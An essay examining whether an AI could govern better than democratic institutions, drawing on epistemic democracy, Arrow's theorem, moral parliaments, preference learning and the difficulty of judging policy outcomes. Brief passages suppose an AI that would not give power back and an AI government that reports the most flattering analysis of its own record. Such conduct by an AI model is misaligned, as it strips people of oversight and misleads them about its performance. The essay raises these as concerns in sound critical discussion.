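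Nadia Urbinati, another political theorist, argues that epistemic democrats judge democracy by the wrong standard. She sees democracy as government by opinion, whose procedures are valuable because they let people decide as equals and change their minds later, including after they have decided badly. If the point were to produce right answers, we would have little reason to regret replacing elections with a device that produced more of them. An instrumentalist can answer that bad decisions can harm people in ways that a later reversal can't undo, for example if the council keeps the higher limit and a driver kills a child as a result.

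Jeremy Waldron's objection starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics. People need a common decision, but they disagree about what it should be, and even about what justice requires. They can't each follow their own view because a street, for example, can have only one speed limit, and the people who lose the vote have to live with it. Waldron argues that even if there are moral facts, their existence makes little practical difference, because each side will believe that it has the facts right.

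An AI's verdict would be one more opinion in this dispute unless people had a special reason to trust it. Schwartzberg argues that such a reason is hard to find, because reasonable people who disagree about which outcomes are just cannot agree on which procedure reaches just outcomes more often. This is an objection to premise 3, the claim that an AI does or will govern better. She also objects to premise 2, since she thinks that much of what democracies decide is not plausibly true or false.

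### Why disagreement is weak evidence

A question can have a correct answer even when people disagree about it. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves. Even when a jury can't agree, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't.

A more careful argument against correct answers is based on lasting disagreement. Informed people of goodwill still disagree about how much liberty to give up for security, even after listening to each other for years. In the sciences, new evidence usually narrows such disputes. If nothing narrows the moral ones, that may be because there is no fact to discover.

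Rawls offered another explanation, which he called the burdens of judgment. These are the reasons why people who are thinking well can still reach different conclusions:

- The evidence is complex and conflicting.
- People may agree on which considerations matter and still give them different weight.
- Concepts such as fairness are vague and have hard cases.
- People judge in the light of their own lives, and those lives differ.
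- There are often strong moral considerations on both sides of an issue.
- No society has room for every value, so it has to select some and restrict others.

These burdens would produce lasting disagreement even if every political question had a correct answer, so such disagreement is only weak evidence that some questions lack one.

Rawls's list also suggests where an AI might do better than people, since it could take in far more evidence and draw on accounts of millions of lives. That would help if two councillors weigh a child's life against commuting time differently because one has worked in an emergency ward and the other drives a delivery van, but not if there is no scale that measures lives against hours.

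One possible test is whether AIs built by different companies come to agree on moral questions as they become more capable. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar test to guard against power grabs, in which governments might require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan before handing power to them. Agreement would be some evidence that moral questions have correct answers. But the models learn from much of the same text and often from similar human ratings, so they could also agree because they share the same biases.

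### What each view leaves for an AI to do better

Whether an AI has anything to be better at depends on the kind of question and on what makes an answer to it correct. Three views of correctness give different results:

| Question | Moral facts | The society's own values | A fair procedure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the policy cause? | Forecasting effects | Forecasting effects | Forecasting effects, as advice to voters |
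| How should we trade off goods? | Finding the right weights | Working out which weights those values imply | Nothing |
| What kind of society should we be? | Finding the best kind, or ruling out bad ones | Working out what existing commitments require | Nothing |

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, is the most favourable to the argument for AI rule because it allows an AI to be better at answering all three kinds of question. But it doesn't guarantee that every question has one answer. Tyranny might be wrong without there being a correct choice between the city with quiet streets and the city with fast ones. It might also be true that people have a right to govern themselves, in which case an AI that was perfect at finding moral truth would discover that it ought not to rule. Bentham's Bulldog relies on this possibility in his reply to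 the worry about disenfranchisement. He says that if the worry is correct, AIs with better moral reasoning than ours would probably know it. That is reassuring only if people hear the AI's conclusion before they hand over power, or can trust it to give the power back.

If we judge political decisions by a society's own values, an AI could still help a lot, because societies misjudge what their values require. The United States declared that all men are created equal while it permitted slavery, and abolitionists could cite the declaration against slavery. An AI might find such contradictions sooner. It might also find that a council spends far more per life saved on its ambulance service than it would on a lower speed limit.

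However, this standard is often too vague to decide a case. Schwartzberg observes that values such as dignity and equal concern need interpretation before they become law, and that citizens, legislators and judges reasonably disagree about which laws fit them. The standard is also hard to use for deciding whether a society should change its values, because it is based only on the present ones. And it implies that an AI that efficiently enforced a caste system would be governing well, provided the society sincerely believed in caste. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is relying on a standard beyond the society's own values.

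Pure proceduralism holds that a fair procedure makes its result right, and that no other standard applies. On this view, the council's vote makes 20 miles an hour the right limit, just as a draw makes someone the winner of a raffle. An AI that overruled the vote couldn't be more accurate than the council, because there would be no independently correct limit to find. An AI could still give the council predictions of each option's effects. Of the three views, this one weakens premise 2 the most.

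The best-known objection to pure proceduralism is that if only fairness matters, a coin flip could replace an election. Estlund points out that a coin would give everyone an equal chance of changing the outcome, namely zero, and would save the expense of campaigns. He thinks people cannot accept this, and suggests that they want votes to count because they expect voters' views to be at least somewhat intelligent. In the 1997 paper, he argues that adding public debate doesn't remove the problem, because one could still draw at random afterward from every proposal that has any support.

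A proceduralist can reply that a coin flip gives people an equal chance without giving them an equal say. If nine councillors favour the lower limit and one opposes it, most of us would think a coin flip unfair to the nine. Schwartzberg develops a similar alternative, which she calls judgment democracy, in which votes deserve respect as judgments but have no independent standard of correctness to meet. This gives a reason to prefer votes to coins without appealing to right answers. But it also implies that a fair vote of nine to one can never be wrong, even if it excludes women from the professions.

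It is more plausible that different views are right about different political questions than that one view is right about all of them. Slavery is plausibly wrong whatever a society thinks of it, while how much to give up for road safety depends partly on local values, and a vote can settle where the ballpark goes. A single law can also raise more than one kind of question. Schwartzberg describes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which a pollution law's success depends partly on whether pollution falls to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. Democratic procedures decide whether pollution is a public matter and how important the law is. On this mixed view, premise 2 is true of only part of governing. An AI could be better at predicting pollution and detecting grave injustice, but other decisions would have no independent correct answer for it to find.

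### Truth if there is any, compromise if there is none

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that an AI should do what is objectively best if anything is, and otherwise pursue a reasonable compromise among human values. The proposal is meant to work whether or not there are moral facts. For the second case, he imagines a parliament of moral theories, in which each theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. In his example, half the seats go to totalists, who want the greatest total welfare. Thirty per cent go to people with a person-affecting view, who think there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. Twenty per cent go to critical-level theorists, who think an extra life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level.

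The AI first has to find out whether moral truths exist. Bentham's Bulldog says that people can ask it, once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy, because an AI that can discover moral truths can also discover whether there are any. But philosophers dispute whether moral truths exist, and there is no ground truth to check the AI's answer against. Examiners have to take a side if they grade the AI by its conclusion, and if they grade the quality of its arguments instead, they may give high marks to two AIs that disagree. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the worry that ethics can't be verified in the way many other subjects can, and he thinks building AIs that are good at philosophy is difficult but far from hopeless.

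The proposal also doesn't specify what the AI should do if it remains unsure. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent probability to the existence of moral facts and, if they exist, a one-in-three probability that its preferred theory describes them. That theory then has only a 20 per cent chance of being correct. Reorganising a society around it would be reckless, and it would be sensible to give rival theories some weight too. An uncertain AI would therefore adopt some kind of compromise even if moral facts exist, so the proposal's two branches differ in practice only when the AI is close to certain.

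Even if the technical problem of combining conflicting values were solved, the compromise branch would still need a justification. If there are no moral facts, none can make this parliament the right one. Someone has to decide what counts as ideal reflection and justify giving theories seats by headcount. Bentham's Bulldog could say that proportional seats are a fair procedure, but a proceduralist would ask why the seats go to the opinions people would have after ideal reflection rather than their actual opinions. Bentham's Bulldog could instead say that the arrangement follows from values people already share, but then the parliament has no firm basis wherever they don't share them.

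Compromise is also easier for the decisions that interest him most, which are mainly about the resources of outer space. He suggests that current human values could govern the solar system while AIs decide what happens further away. His own examples show how badly a compromise could go without such a division. By totalist standards, the ideal world of a critical-level theorist might have about 1 per cent of the possible value, and by critical-level standards the totalist's ideal world might be worse than nothing. With enough galaxies, some can be used as each theory recommends. A country cannot divide its abortion law in the same way, and both sides may think a halfway law unjust.

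The proposal also leaves out the possibility that human values never converge, however long people reflect. Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes guidance that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which covers this possibility by having three branches where he has two. Claude should follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If not, it should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions develop in ways they endorse. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow the ideals in the document itself, such as honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them. It may be sensible for a chatbot to fall back on its maker's ideals, but if an AI government did the same, a company would have written the standard for everyone's laws.

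## What does greater competence settle when people disagree about goals?

An AI with perfect foresight would still have to choose between outcomes that people value differently. This is hard to see in real politics, because people who want different things usually also disagree about the facts, and each side can hope that better information would change the other's mind. A hypothetical case with no uncertainty separates disagreement about goals from disagreement about facts.

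### An epidemic without uncertainty

Suppose an epidemic reaches a country whose economy produces $1 trillion a year. The government must adopt one of three policies, and everyone knows exactly what each would do. The last three columns give the total loss if each death counts as $2 million, $10 million or $15 million.

| Policy | Deaths | Lost output | Total at $2m a death | Total at $10m | Total at $15m |
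|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4% ($40bn) | $44bn | $60bn | $70bn |
| B | 5,000 | 1% ($10bn) | $20bn | $60bn | $85bn |
| C | 6,000 | 2% ($20bn) | $32bn | $80bn | $110bn |

Under policy C, 1,000 more people die and the country loses $10 billion more than under B, so anyone can reject C without deciding what a life is worth. A minister who proposed C would be making a mistake that a competent adviser would catch.

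Choosing between A and B, however, requires deciding how much preventing a death is worth. A prevents 3,000 more deaths than B and costs $30 billion more, or $10 million for each additional death prevented. Someone who values preventing a death at more than that should choose A, and someone who values it at less should choose B. They can agree on every number in the first two columns and still disagree about the policy. Perhaps there is a true value that an AI could discover, but it could not do so by forecasting.

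An AI could also help by finding a policy that nobody had thought of. If faster testing would hold deaths to 1,900 and the loss of output to 0.9 per cent, it would beat all three policies, and the supporters of A and B could both accept it without giving up anything. Finding such policies may be the most valuable thing expertise does in politics, and vaccines have done something like this for several diseases. But once an adviser has found every such improvement, any further gain on one goal requires a loss on another. Better advice would therefore leave people with fewer disputes, and a larger share of them would be about values.

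### What every reasonable weighting agrees on

Amartya Sen's *Reason and Justice* (2016) offers a general way to describe such cases, using partial orderings, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. For a society that hasn't settled what preventing a death is worth, A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen argues that reasoning can properly stop there. He gives the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better, though it had good reason to eat either.

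Expertise can therefore settle any question that has the same answer under every reasonable weighting of the goals. This covers more cases than ruling out options that are worse in every respect. For example, if no reasonable person would value preventing a death at more than $8 million, then B is the right policy. But somebody has to decide which values are reasonable, and the narrower the range they choose, the less is left for anyone else to decide.

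Sen also distinguishes tentative gaps in a ranking, which more information or thought might close, from gaps that remain when the reasoning is complete. His example of a lasting gap is a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the empty ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After thinking as hard as he can, the man may still be unable to rank the two disasters. An AI could plausibly close many tentative gaps, but policies A and B would remain unranked, because in that example there is nothing more to find out about either policy.

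Sen thinks shared rankings cover many of the most urgent problems in politics. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about how large a role markets should play in a good society, but they agreed that slavery had to end. People who disagree about the good society can also agree on ending famine and the other disasters that Estlund calls primary bads.

Ordinary legislation usually affects more goals at once, which makes agreement rarer. If two policies are equally likely to come out ahead on each of several unrelated goals, the chance that one of them wins on every goal is one in two with two goals, one in 16 with five, and one in 512 with ten. These odds understate the chance of agreement, because real goals are related (a richer country can usually afford better hospitals) and reasonable people don't weigh goals in every possible way. Even so, proposals that almost everyone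 likes tend to pass and drop out of the news, while arguments over taxes and abortion return at every election.

A ruler that avoids obvious mistakes can still be worse for some people. Suppose an AI government would choose A, while a human government would mistakenly choose C. A citizen who values preventing a death at $2 million would be better off with C, because on her valuation C costs $32 billion and A costs $44 billion. She has no reason to prefer C to B, but the AI would choose A, not B. To show that the AI governs better, its defenders would have to compare its priorities with hers, as well as its competence with that of human politicians.

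According to Sen, reasoning alone can't determine which maximal option to take, so an AI that picks either A or B has reasoned correctly. But its superior reasoning gives no grounds for letting the AI, rather than a parliament, make that choice.

### One score for a government

The claim that an AI would govern better seems to assume an overall score on which it would beat human governments. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are incommensurable. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) explains his view that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values cannot be ranked by a common measure because of their nature, rather than our ignorance. Any single score ranks every pair of outcomes or declares them equal. If Berlin is right, such a score must leave out some values or give them weights that nothing justifies.

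Engineers can avoid a single score by keeping the goals separate and looking for the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no goal can improve without another getting worse. In the epidemic, these options are A and B. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, because a system that has to act must still pick one option from the frontier. It can do that only by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a person every time.

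Sen thinks people make too much of incommensurability, the lack of a common unit for comparing options. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without one. Sen sees a difficulty only when our best reasoning can't put one option above the other. He is right that the lack of a common unit doesn't by itself prevent a ranking. Lives and dollars have no natural common unit, yet almost everyone would spend $1,000 to prevent a death. Berlin's view counts against using a single score only if some important choices remain unranked after full reflection.

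One sign that two options are unranked rather than equal is that a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. If the man in Sen's example thought the two disasters were equal, learning that the terrorists would kill 999 people instead of 1,000 should settle his choice. If he is still torn, scoring the disasters as equal misdescribes his view.

There is a good practical argument for using a single score anyway. Suppose a transport department spends $12 million to prevent one death on the railways but refuses to spend $3 million to prevent one on the roads. Moving the $12 million to similar road schemes would save four people instead of one. This is a reason to use the same price everywhere, but it doesn't settle what the price should be. The argument also works best for goals of the same kind, and a government can't trade liberty for equality as easily as it moves money from rail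 to road.

### Three voters and a cycle

Perhaps an AI doesn't need the correct weights, because it could combine the values that people already have. The oldest difficulty with this idea takes only three voters. Suppose they rank three ways of slowing an epidemic:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close schools | Close businesses | Close borders |
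| Ben | Close businesses | Close borders | Close schools |
| Cara | Close borders | Close schools | Close businesses |

Ana and Cara prefer closing schools to closing businesses. Ana and Ben prefer closing businesses to closing borders. Ben and Cara prefer closing borders to closing schools. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on two measures and then puts the winner against the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

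The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking might have to meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: the result runs from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
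3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. In the American election of 2000, for example, whether society preferred Gore to Bush could not depend on what voters thought of Nader.

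Arrow's theorem is that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. A more intelligent AI can't find one that does, because the theorem applies to every possible rule, including those nobody has invented yet. Some theorists conclude, like the political scientist William Riker, that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Others think that a good rule doesn't need to meet all five, and the independence condition is especially controversial. For example, Nader was on the ballot, so voters' opinions of him may be relevant after all.

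Cycles also disappear when people's preferences have enough structure. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of people ranks options consistently if the options lie along one line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. Policies A, B and C fit this pattern if people differ only in how much they value preventing a death. If three voters value this at $3 million, $8 million and $15 million, the middle voter's favourite, B, wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people towards such a pattern. But Ana, Ben and Cara are choosing between measures that differ in several ways at once, so their rankings may not all fit a single line.

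Arrow's rules also use only the order in which people rank the options, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If he was wrong, and an AI could measure how strongly each person feels, it could take into account information that ordinary ballots can't capture. But I don't think this would avoid value judgments, because someone would still have to decide when the strong preference of a few people outweighs the mild preference of many.

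It isn't obvious that a rule for collective decisions should consider only people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares taking money from rich Peter to give to poor Paul with taking it from poor Peter to give to rich Paul. In both cases Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. A rule based only on how they rank the outcomes must treat the two transfers alike, though most people think it matters which man is poor.

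### Seats for moral theories

An AI could use a moral parliament, like the one Bentham's Bulldog proposes, instead of combining individual rankings. Delegates for each moral theory would bargain and then vote. The idea was originally meant for one person who is unsure which theory is true and gives each theory seats according to how likely she thinks it is. Bargaining lets strong convictions count without a common unit for comparing their strength. For example, delegates who care most about preventing deaths could support others on housing in return for support on the epidemic.

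The result depends on how many seats each theory gets. Suppose 55 per cent of citizens hold a theory that favours policy B and 45 per cent hold one that favours A. If seats are proportional to the number of supporters, B has a majority. If they are proportional to the probability that each theory is true, and the AI gives 60 per cent to the one that favours A, A has a majority. The AI's own moral opinion has then decided the matter, even though every theory had delegates. Giving each theory the same number of seats doesn't help, because anyone could double a theory's seats by splitting it into two slightly different versions.

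The outcome also depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51 per cent of the seats can win every vote and has no reason to bargain. If a proposal's chance of passing equals its share of the votes, small groups have votes worth trading, but a policy that few delegates support will sometimes become law. Even a very capable AI that represented every theory faithfully and foresaw every bargain would first need an allocation of seats and a voting rule.

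### Learning values one comparison at a time

An AI has to learn people's values before it can combine them. A common method is to show people two options and make them pick one, then fit a model that predicts their choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what this method misses under internal pluralism, where each person has several priorities that can conflict.

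Some priorities concern the overall pattern of decisions, so they can't settle a single case. Flanigan and Si imagine two goods to divide between two people. An egalitarian wants each person to get one, so she can't say who should get the first good without knowing who will get the second. Across all the possibilities, her reasons for each answer cancel out. If one of the two people is her relative and she has a very slight preference for family, her answers will reflect only that preference. An AI that learned from them would give both goods to the relative, which is close to the worst outcome by her own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number of further comparisons can reveal the missing priority.

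Another problem arises when people are undecided. Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study on who should receive a kidney and found that 18 of 20 participants showed signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth. They then simulated people who, when undecided, chose by flipping a coin, following their top priority, or favouring whoever was most like themselves. The weights learned from these choices were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights were usually still good, losing between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the difference in value between the best and worst options. In the worst cases, however, the loss was between 17 and 39 per cent of the largest such difference.

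Letting the simulated people say they were undecided greatly reduced the error. In one typical setting, the error after 100 questions was less than a tenth of the error with forced choices, even when the forced choices followed exactly the pattern the learner expected. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse this option to avoid thinking. Their results are a reason to ask better questions, including asking people directly about their priorities, but they don't show that an AI could never learn someone's values. The results also concern one person at a time, and even a perfect account of everyone's values would leave the conflicts between people unresolved.

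People who disagree can sometimes approve of the same answer from an AI. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. On every issue, at least one response won high approval from both sides. The most successful kind gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of these responses differed by less than 5 per cent. This is encouraging for AI as an adviser or mediator, but the participants were approving a description of their disagreement, and lawmakers would still have to decide whether an abortion is legal.

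### Who chooses the rule?

Defenders of AI rule can point out that human institutions also use imperfect rules to combine people's preferences. Suppose 100 voters choose among strict, moderate and light restrictions during an epidemic. Forty prefer strict, then moderate, then light. Thirty-five prefer light, then moderate, then strict. The other 25 prefer moderate, then light, then strict.

If the option with the most first choices wins, strict restrictions win with 40 votes. If the top two go to a runoff, moderate drops out and light beats strict by 60 to 40. If each option faces each of the others, moderate wins, beating strict by 60 to 40 and light by 65 to 35. Real democracies use the first two methods, and neither is obviously correct. If a parliament can govern legitimately with a rule that gives up something of value, it would be unfair to reject an AI merely because its rule does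 the same.

This is a good reply to the claim that Arrow's theorem disqualifies AI in particular. But an AI that knew every voter's ranking would still have to choose one of these methods, and its choice would decide whether the restrictions were strict, moderate or light.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) makes a related distinction between systems whose outputs reflect many views and systems that give people authority over the categories, the evidence and the method of combining judgments. In one of its cases, a project to train an image generator on ideas of inclusive public space, participants from community organisations helped reduce 634 concepts to six criteria. Their 37,710 comparisons were then converted into training targets by majority vote. Many comparisons were neutral, which might have meant that a participant saw a balanced trade-off or that the picture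 showed too little to judge. The trained model was still preferred more often than the original, so the method worked in one sense. The example, from Mushkani's own earlier research, illustrates the distinction but does not test how common the problem is.

Letting citizens vote on the rule doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because that vote needs a rule too. Every constitution faces the same regress, and at some point people start with a procedure they can live with. If citizens can later replace the rule, they keep a large part of governing and delegate only the rule's application. But an AI that chooses the rule and can refuse to change it has the final say, even if it has counted everyone's values.

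## Can a government's performance be judged when results come slowly and only once?

People who agree on what a government should achieve still need a way to tell whether it has. Crashes and missed cancers come to light fairly quickly, but a pension reform may take decades to show its effects, and by then later governments will have changed the taxes and retirement age it depended on.

An AI could govern better than people, but if its results took decades to appear, it would be hard to know this. The case for banning human drivers rests on crash records that outsiders can inspect. A duty to accept AI rule because it gets better results would need similar evidence.

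### Kind and wicked environments

In the early 20th century, a New York physician was known for recognising typhoid before it was obvious. He would feel a patient's tongue and predict typhoid, and he was right every time, but he was also carrying the disease from one tongue to the next on his unwashed hands.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer use this story in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015) to show how experience can mislead. They call a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and connects each outcome to the action that produced it, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

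An environment is kind to the extent that the setting in which someone gathers experience matches the one in which she applies it. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires people by their test scores. She never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the people she hires also get the best mentors, they may do well even if the test is worthless. And the pool of applicants may change without her noticing, so her past experience no longer applies.

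Governments have all of these problems. A government sees the effects of the bill it passed but not of the one it rejected. If it expects a region to prosper and builds a motorway there, the region may prosper because of the motorway. More data may not help, because these errors are systematic and don't average out.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that experts develop real skill only where they have reliable cues to learn from and long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders often have both, but long-term political forecasters don't. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained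 newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such long-term prediction is impossible. They ask how anyone could know what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

None of this favours human rulers over AI. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of algorithms. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. The algorithms' main advantage is consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. An AI could therefore make better predictions than ministers even where everyone finds prediction hard, provided there is at least a weak pattern to use.

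Kahneman and Klein add that building such an algorithm requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. They were writing about fairly simple statistical tools. Current AI systems can reason about a case unlike any on record, so they can attempt decisions that don't meet these requirements, but the requirements still limit which AI decisions anyone can check.

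### Problems with no final test

The word "wicked" also has an older use in the study of government. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) applies it to nearly all problems of public policy, in the sense of tricky rather than evil. Wicked problems lack a clear goal and a clear sign of success, unlike tame problems such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves.

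A government's performance is hard to judge partly because a policy's effects continue almost indefinitely, and late effects can outweigh early ones. A planner who stops evaluating a policy after five years may record a success that becomes a failure in the sixth. Large policies are also "one-shot" operations. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it, and an experimental school curriculum still affects its pupils when they are adults.

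Even when the results are known, people can disagree about what they show. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that hires more police to reduce street crime. Arrests go up, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Critics can say the plan failed, while supporters can say crime would have risen more without it, and nobody can rerun those years with the old police force to find out.

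Rittel and Webber exaggerate when they say there is no opportunity to learn by trial and error. A council can lower a speed limit for a year and raise it again, and governments sometimes test social policies by random assignment, as doctors test drugs. Their argument is much stronger for decisions that are large and hard to reverse. Even a well-run experiment can take a very long time to give the right answer.

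### A verdict that changed

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 poor families living in high-poverty housing projects in five cities and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a housing voucher that they could use at first only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10 per cent, along with help finding a home. Another received an ordinary voucher without that restriction. The control group received no voucher.

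HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing* summarises an evaluation that followed the families for 10 to 15 years. Over the same period, Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2013) found that adults had better physical and mental health and felt better about their lives. But the researchers detected no effect on the families' economic outcomes or on young people's schooling. Anyone who judged the programme by whether it lifted families out of poverty would have been disappointed.

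Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records up to 2012 to follow up the same families. Among children who were under 13 when their families joined, those in the restricted-voucher group earned on average $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48 per cent of these children's families had used the voucher, so the estimated gain for the children who moved was larger, at $3,477 a year, or 31 per cent of the control group's average. The younger children in the voucher group were also more likely to go to college. Those who were 13 to 18 when their families joined gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because moving disrupted their friendships.

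The earlier evaluators had missed this mainly because they looked too soon. Their earnings data ended in 2008 and included only 552 observations of the younger children's earnings at 24 or older. Chetty and colleagues show that those data would have given an estimated gain of $1,841, larger than the later figure, but with a margin of error wide enough to include a loss of nearly $800. Combining younger and older children would also have hidden the effect, because gains in one group cancelled losses in the other.

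Researchers who test enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance. Chetty and colleagues had a specific reason to look at age, because children who moved when younger had gained more in a separate study of more than five million families. When they reshuffled the groups at random 5,000 times, fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a subgroup with results as strong across five outcomes. The finding is probably real, although it depends on one set of families.

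Chetty and colleagues estimate that, if the gains last, the extra tax these children pay will more than cover the added cost of moving them. A ruler judged on earnings after ten years would therefore have scored poorly for a policy that may eventually pay for itself. This policy was also unusually easy to evaluate, because it had random assignment, thousands of families, and tax records that tracked people across state lines. Most laws apply to everyone at once, so there is no control group.

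### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Without a control group, a verdict depends heavily on how someone analyses the data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by giving 73 teams, 161 researchers in total, the same survey data from many countries. Each team tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits.

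The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since 83 per cent of participants had taught courses on data analysis. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's analytical choices and expected them to explain most of the differences, but they explained very little. Analyses also vary outside social science. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, 70 teams that analysed the same set of brain scans all prepared the data differently, and this affected their conclusions.

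The sociologist Per Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks it would be an overreaction to distrust social science because of this result. He points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses at once. They could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of support, from healthcare to housing, and immigration might well reduce support for one kind of spending and increase it for another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to copy a common research situation, in which people have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than find the best possible test.

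Engzell is probably right that a more precise question would have produced more agreement. But people rarely ask precise questions about governments. "Has this government's immigration policy weakened the welfare state?" is at least as vague as the question the teams received, and an election or a review of an AI's performance would depend on the answers to many questions like it.

An AI government that assessed its own record could choose the most flattering of many defensible analyses without falsifying any data. Outside reviewers could prevent this by fixing the method before the results arrive, but they would have to know in advance what to look for. In Moving to Opportunity, that would have meant deciding in the 1990s to analyze the younger and older children separately and to wait until they were about 25.

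### How many decisions would it take?

Suppose these difficulties disappeared, so that everyone agreed on what counts as a serious failure and could see at once whether one had happened. Suppose also that human governments fail seriously in 10 per cent of their major decisions and an AI in only 5 per cent. Halving the rate of disaster would be an enormous improvement. The number of decisions needed to detect it comes from a standard formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates:

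n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 gives the test a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between two equally good rulers. The number 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. The comparison therefore needs about 430 decisions by the AI and 430 comparable ones by people.

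Waymo's cars complete 430 trips very quickly, but no country makes that many constitutional decisions. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times since 1789, and Congress formally declared war eleven times between then and 1945. A government that made one such decision every year would need more than four centuries to make 430. The world also can't follow two emissions paths and compare the results, because there is only one atmosphere.

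A short record provides very little evidence of how well a government makes decisions. If an AI had a 5 per cent chance of serious failure on each major decision and a human government had a 10 per cent chance, the human government would still have no more failures than the AI after 20 decisions each about 39 per cent of the time. It would get through all 20 without a serious failure about one time in eight.

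Fewer decisions are needed if the difference is very large. If human governments failed half the time and the AI 5 per cent of the time, fewer than 20 decisions on each side would be enough to show the difference. A defender of AI rule who expects superintelligence to be that much better can expect the evidence to arrive sooner. But the AI would have to make those decisions for real, so people would have to give it power before they knew whether they should.

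Pooling decisions from many countries would also be faster, since 43 countries making ten major decisions each would supply the 430. But the decisions would have to be comparable, and Rittel and Webber think that important policy problems are essentially unique. They warn planners against copying San Francisco's subway solutions in a city that looks similar, because differences in where people live and how they commute may matter more than the similarities. Countries also share recessions and wars, so ten governments that fail in the same crisis provide less evidence than ten that fail separately.

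### Learning from the past and from simulations

Perhaps people could test an AI on the thousands of decisions already in the historical record instead of waiting for new ones. The AI could study every recorded war and budget, and testers could hide the outcomes and ask what it would have done. The study of five million families shows that historical data can work well, because even without random assignment it correctly suggested what Chetty and colleagues would find in the experiment.

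That study succeeded because it covered a huge number of similar moves under fairly stable conditions. Records of wars before nuclear weapons are a much weaker guide to wars after them. It is also hard to hide the outcomes from an AI trained on history books, which describe how most of the wars ended. Even a perfect forecast of what happened can't show what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

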